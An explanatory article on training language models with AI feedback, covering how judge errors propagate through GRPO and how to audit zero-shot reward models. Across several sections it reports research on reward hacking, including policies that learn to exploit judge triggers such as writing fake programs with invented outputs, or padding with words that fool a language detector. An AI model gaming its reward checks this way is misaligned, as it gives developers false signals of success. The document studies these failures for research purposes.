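# The reliability of AI feedback in training and how to audit zero-shot reward models

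## What AI feedback and zero-shot reward models are

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods for training one AI model on the judgments of another. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In chess, the reward comes from the result of the game. A news summary or a reply to a patient has no such built-in score, so chatbot developers first got rewards from people, who read pairs of answers and marked the better one. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and RLAIF replaces the human judges with a second model.

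The *policy* is the model being trained. The *judge* is the model whose verdicts supply the reward (papers also call it a critic, verifier, grader or annotator), and its scores, preferences and written critiques are the *AI feedback*. A *reward model* is any model that turns an output into a reward. A general model serves as a *zero-shot reward model* when a developer has it score outputs on a task without training it on labelled examples of that task. This is attractive because a developer can describe a new task in a sentence and have a reward for it the same afternoon, but it is harder to find out whether the reward is any good.

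### How a policy learns from rewards

A language model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. They collect prompts $x$ with good answers $y$, written by people or by a stronger model called the *teacher*, and adjust the policy to lower $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability it gives each answer. The quality of this step matters a good deal for later training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the early gains credited to AI feedback in open chatbots were due to the use of a weak teacher at this step.

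Imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and, for tone or safety, there is often no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. So the next step is to collect preference pairs. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks one as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$. This is the first step where the judge can replace the annotator.

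A reward model then learns to predict these choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, which raises winners' scores relative to losers'. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that, in practice, the reward model is a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. The model fits whatever regularities the labels contain, so if the annotator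 favours long answers, the best fit includes a high score for length.

The policy now trains to earn high scores, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model it started as. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of an imperfect reward model.

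They also give the exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Because the score is in the exponent, a small scoring error can have a large effect. If the reward model overrates one answer by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy favours that answer over correctly scored rivals by an extra factor of $e^5$, about 148. A larger $\beta$ shrinks this factor, but it also reduces what the policy can learn from correct scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same solution to fit the policy directly to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the judge affects the policy only through its labels.

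Many recent experiments use another algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO instead draws a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, scores them all, and takes the group's average as the expectation. An answer's *advantage* is its distance from that average in units of the group's standard deviation:

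$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (roughly a word) in the answer gets the same advantage. Advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high does not change them, but a judge that scores only one answer two points too high distorts them.

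### Constitutional AI and the first comparisons with human labels

The idea of RLAIF comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to turn down harmful requests without any human labels for harmful answers, and wrote 16 short principles for it. In a supervised stage, a chatbot answered provocative prompts, criticised each answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, and a pretrained model was trained on the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning stage, that model produced pairs of answers, which were given to a judge model as multiple-choice questions with a principle attached. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became training targets for a reward model. Bai and colleagues mixed the resulting 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons on harmlessness with 135,296 human-labelled ones on helpfulness. They claimed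 that crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human harm labels, and that it was almost never evasive. Based on the trend across model sizes, they expected judges with more than 52 billion parameters to rival reward models trained on human feedback at recognising the better answer. The process still relied on people for the helpfulness labels and for hand-written examples of the task in the judge's prompt.

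Bai and colleagues had not compared AI labels directly with human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did so at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, on three tasks, with a judge much larger than the policy. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels (RLAIF) to those from a model that was only fine-tuned 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels (RLHF). For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF policy's and 64% of the fine-tuned model's. Lee and colleagues concluded from these three tasks that AI feedback could perform as well as human feedback, and they estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither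 kind of feedback improved meaningfully on the fine-tuned model once they corrected for answer length.

Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI, and Lambert says AI feedback in training became more widespread in late 2024 and 2025. By then, reinforcement learning was working well in mathematics and programming, where a checker can verify the result, and developers wanted a training signal nearly as reliable for questions without checkable answers.

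### Four sources of an AI reward

In both of those early projects, most of the reward came from a *reward model trained on AI labels*. The judge labels a batch of pairs once, and a second network learns to predict the labels and does all the scoring during training. Only the labelling can be zero-shot, because the second network has trained on thousands of examples of the task, even if no person labelled them. The network also goes out of date, because it learned from the initial policy's outputs and the policy produces outputs less and less like them as it changes.

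A *prompted judge* scores outputs directly, without a separately trained reward model. In the variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, an off-the-shelf model rates each output from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average rating weighted by the model's own probabilities, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$, so a judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a score of 7.4. Lee and colleagues then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1. Raters preferred summaries from a policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size.

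This is zero-shot in the ordinary sense because nobody trains the judge for the task, and the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. Adding examples does not always help. When Lee and colleagues had judges compare pairs of summaries, agreement with human preferences fell from 77.4% with detailed instructions alone to 69.8% with eight examples added. On harmlessness, a couple of examples raised agreement slightly.

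A zero-shot judge can still depend on human labels. For the pairwise labels, Lee and colleagues picked the best-performing prompt for each task after trying variants on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs. The winning prompt for summaries contained no examples, but they had used human labels to choose it. A task is *unseen* only if nobody has trained or checked the reward model on data that includes it, which is a stricter condition than zero-shot.

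A *rubric judge* answers many small questions in place of one large one. The rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for the individual prompt. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit. It requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and adds softer principles about clarity and engaging language. The judge decides for each criterion $k$ whether it holds ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

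$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Negative weights mark faults, and an answer that avoids a fault earns the weight's absolute value. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A rubric judge is zero-shot in the sense that it may have had no training for the task, but the rubric adds a lot of task knowledge to its prompt. In one method that Lambert describes, a model is given an ideal answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Part of the risk therefore moves from the judge to whoever wrote the rubric.

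*Image-text similarity* works without any written verdict. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images that map pictures and sentences into one space of vectors. Their reward is the cosine of the angle between the vector $v$ of the current camera image and the vector $u$ of a task description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling":

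$$R = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This approach is called "learning-free (zero-shot)" because no one collects labels or fits a reward model for the task. The basic version needs only one sentence, so anything missing from that sentence is also missing from the reward.

### One prompt, four answers, one wrong score

A hypothetical example shows how a judge's mistake affects GRPO. The prompt asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, and the policy writes four answers, A to D. A sound judge scores them 8, 5, 4 and 3 out of 10. Another judge agrees on the first three but gives D a 9, even though D presents a made-up law of physics with an impressive formula.

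| Answer | Sound score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: air pressure is lower there | 8 | +1.60 | 8 | +0.73 |
| B: mentions pressure, muddles the rest | 5 | 0.00 | 5 | −0.73 |
| C: blames the cold air | 4 | −0.53 | 4 | −1.21 |
| D: made-up law with a formula | 3 | −1.07 | 9 | +1.21 |

Training now encourages answer D the most of the four, when before it discouraged D the most, and it encourages the correct answer less than half as strongly as before. Answer B is also worse off, although its score didn't change, because D's 9 raised the average. Every token of D gets the same +1.21, so the policy learns the confident phrasing along with the false physics.

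Pass-or-fail rewards make the effect starker. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a unanimous group, in which every answer gets the same verdict, provides no training signal because all its advantages are zero. If only A deserves a pass and the judge fails it, the group becomes unanimous and the one good answer has no effect on training. If all four answers are wrong and the judge passes one, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the highest value possible in a group of four, and the prompt's entire training signal comes from the judge's mistake. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups would be unanimous at the usual size of eight. One wrong verdict in any of these groups would create a false training signal. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the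 standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but never their sign.

### Proxy rewards, errors and reward hacking

The *proxy reward* is the reward the judge gives, and the *true reward* measures what the designer wanted to reward. A *false positive* is a bad output that the judge accepts, like answer D, and a *false negative* is a good output that it rejects. For a judge that compares pairs, the corresponding quantity is the *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two outputs that differ in quality.

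Judges differ widely in how often they err and in which direction. Mahmoud and colleagues had several models apply rubrics to answers on science questions and compared each verdict with the majority vote of three stronger models. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited a criterion in 5.5% of verdicts and wrongly denied one in 2.4%. The weaker judges erred overwhelmingly by giving undeserved credit. The figures were 19.8% and 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, and 31.0% and 1.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are shares of all verdicts, so the rate of undeserved credit among criteria that an answer fails must be higher.

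The three-model vote is an example of a *reference judgment*, a stronger verdict that researchers measure a judge against. Exact checks, single stronger models and people can also provide the reference. A reference can also be wrong. The panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with human graders (macro-F1), which is about as well as human graders agree with one another.

*Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. It needs an *exploitable error*, a false positive whose trigger the policy can learn to produce. The policy can learn little from a judge's random errors, but if the judge reliably favours answers with formulas, the policy can learn to include them. Reward hacking has been observed since the start of RLAIF, when Bai and colleagues found that over-trained policies reacted too harshly to harmful prompts or padded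 their replies with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes in rubric training. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, which a better judge can fix. Or the rubric may leave out something important, in which case even a judge that applies it perfectly can favour the worse answer.

Anyone who wants to train on AI verdicts therefore faces three questions: how the judge's competence affects the policy, how to audit a judge on an unseen task, and when people must still do the evaluating. Early results on the first question are surprising. On summaries, the largest judge that Lee and colleagues tried agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and the smallest only 62.7%. Yet the policy trained on the small judge's labels beat the fine-tuned model in 68% of comparisons, against 71% with the large judge, a difference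 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Auditing is difficult because those agreement figures depend on human labels, which an unseen task lacks. On the third question, Lee and colleagues held that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

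## Theory and tests of how judge errors affect training

Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries showed that a weak judge can train nearly as good a policy as a strong one. This is partly because random mistakes average out over many answers, so the policy still improves, but more slowly. Mistakes that follow a pattern the policy can learn do not average out. To compare the two cases, several research groups have added known errors to otherwise reliable checkers and trained policies on the results.

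### Random errors shrink the learning signal

Take a judge that passes or fails each answer. Let $r^*$ be the true reward (1 for a good answer, 0 for a bad one) and $\tilde r$ the judge's verdict. The judge passes a bad answer with probability $p$, the false-positive rate, and fails a good one with probability $q$, the false-negative rate. The errors are *random* if these probabilities depend only on whether the answer is good. A bad answer then earns $p$ on average and a good one earns $1-q$, and one formula covers both:

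$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = p + (1-p-q)\,r^*$$

Every answer gets the same $p$, and GRPO subtracts the group's average, so $p$ cancels. What survives is the difference between good and bad answers, multiplied by

$$J = 1 - p - q$$

$J$ is Youden's index, a test's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that tosses a coin. It is also 0 for a judge that passes everything, since then $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. For a judge that compares pairs, the equivalent factor is one minus twice the selection error.

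*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. One AI verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, so $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.502$. If a policy solves 40% of its problems, its average reward with an exact checker is 0.40, so right answers lie 0.60 above the average and wrong ones 0.40 below it. With the AI verifier, right answers earn 0.838 on average and wrong ones 0.336, and the policy's average reward is 0.537. Right answers then lie 0.301 above the average and wrong ones 0.201 below it, about half as far in each case. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, so its $J$ was about 0.90.

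### What the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and this makes the loss uneven across problems. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, both derive the result. In a large group, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}, \qquad m = p + J s$$

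where $s$ is the share of answers that are good and $m$ is the average verdict. When the policy solves 40% of its attempts, the AI verifier and an exact checker give almost the same $\sigma$ (0.499 and 0.490), so the signal still falls by about half.

On a hard problem that the policy solves only 5% of the time, the difference is larger. An exact checker fails nearly every attempt, so $\sigma$ is only 0.218 and the gap between right and wrong answers is 4.59. The AI verifier passes a third of the wrong answers, which raises $\sigma$ to 0.480 and cuts the gap to 1.05, less than a quarter of its size under the exact checker. At the other extreme, where the policy solves 95% of its attempts, 28% of the gap remains. A judge's random errors therefore do the most harm on problems where either right or wrong answers are rare.

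### Learning, standing still and unlearning

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the whole course of training on one prompt. With $b$ for the probability of a bad answer and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the simplest version is

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether bad answers become more or less common. If $J$ is above zero, bad answers die out. At zero, nothing changes on average. Below zero, the judge rewards bad answers more often than good ones, and the bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate": a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 should bring the policy to the same place as a perfect one in roughly twice as many steps, though by the calculation above it would take longer than that on hard problems. The exception is $b = 1$, where the policy never produces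 a good answer to reinforce and so stays where it is.

Random judge errors leave the final accuracy unchanged only when there is no KL penalty. With the penalty, training settles where the reward balances the pull towards the initial policy, so a weaker reward leaves the model closer to that policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts. In theory, this loss can be large when the penalty's strength, $\beta$, is high, but it is negligible when $\beta$ is low. For a policy that starts at 20% accuracy, their formula gives a final accuracy of 68% with an exact checker and 41% with the AI verifier above when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, both figures exceed 99.9%.

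### How much random error real training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They treated the results of unit tests, which check whether code gives the right output, as the truth. They then randomly flipped these verdicts at chosen rates and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Each run went through 10,239 problems twice, and they ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

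| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The order matches the theory's prediction, and the direction clearly changes at zero. The fall at −0.1 is much steeper than the formula implies, with speed proportional to $J$. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and scored zero, and that this pushed $J$ lower still. The runs did not converge in 1,410 training steps, so the experiment does not test whether noisy and exact rewards lead to the same final accuracy.

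Two other studies flipped every verdict on some prompts, so that right answers failed and wrong ones passed. If a fraction $f$ of prompts is flipped, both error rates equal $f$ and $J = 1 - 2f$. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics this way with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with none flipped. Training failed with 50% flipped, where $J$ is zero.

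Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems. Late in training, the model passed an average of 89.0% of unit tests with exact rewards, 88.4% when rewards were flipped in 20% of groups, 87.0% at 30%, 80.6% at 40% and 35.5% at 50%. These averages come from three to six runs per setting and only 90 test problems. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of flipping 20% of groups, compared with exact rewards, runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a modest loss is possible.

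Flipping a whole group is a mild error because it reverses every advantage in the group but leaves the sizes unchanged. Plesner and colleagues show that the average update is then $(1-2f)$ times the correct one, before PPO-style clipping (a cap on how far one update can move the policy). Flipping single outputs did more harm. With 10% of verdicts flipped, and hence the same $J$ of 0.8, the best score was 89.1% for whole groups and 86.4% for single outputs, compared with 90.0% for exact rewards. Flipping single unit-test results gave 85.4%. The last two figures each come from only two runs.

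Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that flipping single outputs would only slow training and barely affect the final result, so they flipped whole questions. The make-up of the groups suggests why single-output flips can do more harm. Plesner and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, so at a 10% flip rate, 90% of groups have no flips when whole groups are flipped, but only 19% ($0.9^{16}$) have none when outputs are flipped individually. Unanimous groups, which Bay and Yearick's figures suggest are common, add to the difference. Flipping a whole unanimous group does no harm because the group stays unanimous, whereas flipping one of its outputs creates a false signal.

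### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The $J$ model treats all bad answers alike, but real judges do not. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *systematic* if it depends on the prompt or on a property of the answer, such as its format, its language or a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

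For example, suppose a policy solves 20% of its problems, and 5% of its answers, right and wrong alike, contain the word "certainly". A judge grades perfectly, except that it passes every answer with that word. Its false-positive rate is 5% and its $J$ is 0.95, far better than the AI verifier on MATH-500. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while an answer without it gets 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common, which raises the false-positive rate. Eventually every answer contains the word and passes. All answers in each group then get the same reward, so all advantages are zero and the policy's skill stays where it was at that point.

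A judge that passes a random 5% of wrong answers starts with the same $J$, but those answers share no feature that training could amplify.

Single symbols and stock openings can trigger false positives in AI judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues found that such inputs, submitted without an answer, raised Llama-3-70B's average false-positive rate to 80.6%. When they trained a policy with a judge that had this weakness, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

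### Planted triggers in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so that they could control the trigger and still know whether each answer was correct at every step. They planted one error at a time in the checker and trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Both models initially solved about a fifth of the problems. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

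| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

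Random errors lowered Qwen's score by a few points and OLMo's by somewhat more. The formatting rule did almost no damage, because the policies stopped using the mark and kept learning. The systematic false positives did far more damage, and the two keywords had very different effects even though the rule was the same for both.

The difference came from the style of answer that accompanied each keyword. Under the "Certainly" rule, the model put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Under the "python" rule, it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output with an arbitrary number. Training had reinforced the whole style, which in the "python" case replaced the arithmetic. Before training, Qwen found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 86.2% of problems. After training, the figure was 4.0% with the "python" trigger and 90.0% with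 "Certainly", close to the 91.0% for exact rewards. A policy that stalls can therefore still be able to solve the problems, whereas the collapsed policy had lost that ability.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. They take the outputs $y$ that contain it and average the advantages $A^*(y)$ that an exact checker would have given them:

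$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. They estimated this for three-word phrases in 9,216 outputs of the untrained model, then ran 51 training runs with a different phrase as the trigger in each. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
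|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that go with correct answers become more common as those answers do, and training reaches a plateau. If a phrase goes with wrong answers and is rare at the start, the reward for correct work outweighs its effect and the phrase disappears. If it is common at the start, the policy learns to produce the phrase instead of correct work. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the policy ended up repeating the prompt over and over and never gave an answer.

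The effect of a judge error also depends on how consistently it occurs. When the "python" rule applied only 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was almost normal. This was probably because a fake program now received an average reward of 0.5 and a correct sum received 1, so arithmetic brought more reward once the policy could solve more than half of its problems. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on which answers are truly correct, so halving the rule's reliability does not change it. At 80% reliability, Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps, although it stayed below normal.

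The policy also has to produce a trigger before it can exploit it. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that had destroyed the other two models had no effect on it. Rules that passed any wrong answer of a certain length were hard to exploit and mostly slowed training. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

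With an exact checker on every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued mostly recovered, but the "python" run needed one on every second step to avoid collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

These experiments use one simple task and one hand-made flaw at a time. They show that a small flaw can ruin training, but not how often a real judge's flaws do.

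### Whether J predicts the outcome

Rad and colleagues recommend measuring $J$ early, because more training cannot help if $J$ is zero or negative. Egashira and colleagues object that no average error rate measured at the start, including $J$, can be used to predict what training will do. Rad and colleagues are right when errors are random, because $p$ and $q$ stay fixed and so does $J$. When errors are systematic, the policy changes $p$ and $q$ as it learns, so Egashira and colleagues are right.

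Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates, and say that their equation then gives the direction of change at each moment. Even this weaker claim fails for the "python" trigger. The checker in that run passed every right answer, so $q$ was zero and $J$ equalled $1 - p$, which cannot be negative. The theory predicts that accuracy would at worst stop rising, but it fell from about 20% to 0.6%. The equation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of passing, whereas in this run one kind of bad answer always passed and replaced the ordinary working, most of which failed.

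The theory can also predict too little progress. In another test, the checker marked every correct answer written in English as wrong. At the start, nearly all correct answers were in English, so $J$ was close to zero and the theory predicts almost no progress. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo got around the checker by inserting repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

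A lower rate of systematic error does not guarantee a better result either. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the rule that passes nearly right answers, so that it passed only answers above the true value or only answers below it. The narrower rule made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse policies, probably because it taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

A low $J$ is a good reason to reject a judge whose errors look random, but a high $J$ is little evidence of safety until someone has searched for triggers.

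### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

At a $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. They conclude that false positives are more dangerous and link the result to their analysis of late training. But in that analysis, bad answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives, as $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$, which supports the opposite conclusion.

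The standard deviation offers a better explanation. The untrained policy solved only 12.8% of the problems, so most of its answers were wrong, and a judge with a high false-positive rate passed many of them. If every problem had that average solve rate, the $J/\sigma$ formula would give a signal 2.3 times as strong with the false-negative judge as with the false-positive judge. In groups of eight, which Rad and colleagues used, the ratio is only about 1.25, because in many groups every answer gets the same verdict. By the same formula, random false positives should do more harm than random false negatives until the policy gets more than half of its attempts right, after which the order reverses.

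The other evidence on which kind of random error is worse is mixed, as one would expect if the answer depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues found that a 50% false-positive rate hurt Qwen more than a 50% false-negative rate (82.2% against 84.1%), while false negatives hurt OLMo more (80.0% against 87.4%). Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to put precision first, which means avoiding false positives, but the current version of that paper no longer supports the advice. Plesner and colleagues point out that swapping the two error rates in their test leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged for any group of properly formatted answers, so the test cannot show which kind of error is worse.

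When a judge's errors are systematic, training steers the policy away from false negatives, which reduce its reward, and towards false positives, which increase it. This matters for AI feedback because AI judges tend to accept wrong answers, as the verifier on MATH-500 did, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. There are exceptions, such as AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model mentioned by Gupta and Joshi, which wrongly passed only 2.0% of answers in a test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

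False negatives can also harm training. A policy can avoid a format that the judge wrongly rejects, but it can't adapt to a judge that rejects every answer in a subject. In a study by Xu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy scored 51.82 when trained with an ordinary rule-based checker and 54.46 when a small model was added to accept correct answers that the rules had rejected.

### What the distinction leaves unexplained

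Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the contradictions in this literature disappear once one separates random errors from exploitable ones. This distinction explains the dispute over $J$ and the large harm from systematic false positives well, but it does not explain why models respond so differently to the same random errors. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning. Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, coped with a $J$ of 0.2.

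One explanation is that training on easy-to-check problems mostly brings out what a model already knows. Lv and colleagues tested this with a reward that ignored the answer and gave 0.025 for each appearance of 40 stock phrases such as "First I need to". Qwen-2.5-7B still peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. Its accuracy later declined, as it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports that models tolerate noisy rewards on tasks where they were already strong, but do poorly with them elsewhere. If so, a successful run with a bad judge may be better evidence of the policy's existing ability than of the judge's reliability.

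Some of Qwen's apparent robustness may not come from learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which purely random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. A later study found that the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. Other researchers attribute the gain to the clipping rule in the training algorithm or the strength of the model, and the cause is still disputed. The question affects much of the evidence because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

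Wrong answer keys fit neither category, because the error is tied to a particular question rather than random, and no keyword or format triggers it across questions. A wrong key rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so $J$ is negative on that question even if the average over all questions is high. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests the hardest case, in which the official answer to each affected question is replaced with the model's most common wrong answer among 96 samples. Qwen models improved on new problems even when nearly all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems, which suggests that they had memorised the wrong answers.

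The investment firm Bridgewater (2026), presenting a paper by Zhu and Kang, disputes that models learn well from wrong answers. Earlier datasets of supposedly 100% wrong answers contained many correct ones, because the checkers used to select them had marked correct answers wrong. Gupta and Joshi put the share of correct answers in one such dataset at 16.4%. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, training on entirely wrong answers lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, and even 10% wrong answers lowered it by 1.5 points. Such contamination might explain part of the Qwen result, since a checker also decided which answers counted as wrong there.

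The training set-up explains other differences. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped single verdicts at random and, according to Gupta and Joshi, saw scores fall by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes over the data and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

AI judges combine all these kinds of error, and Plesner and colleagues' last experiment suggests how that affects training. Instead of running the unit tests, they had a model read the code and predict whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, against 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the small one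 wrongly passed more failures. The decline with the small judge looks like reward hacking, although there was only one run per judge and Plesner and colleagues did not identify a trigger. Even with the small judge, the policy ended well above its untrained score of 48.7%, though some of that gain may have come from learning to finish its answers in the required format.

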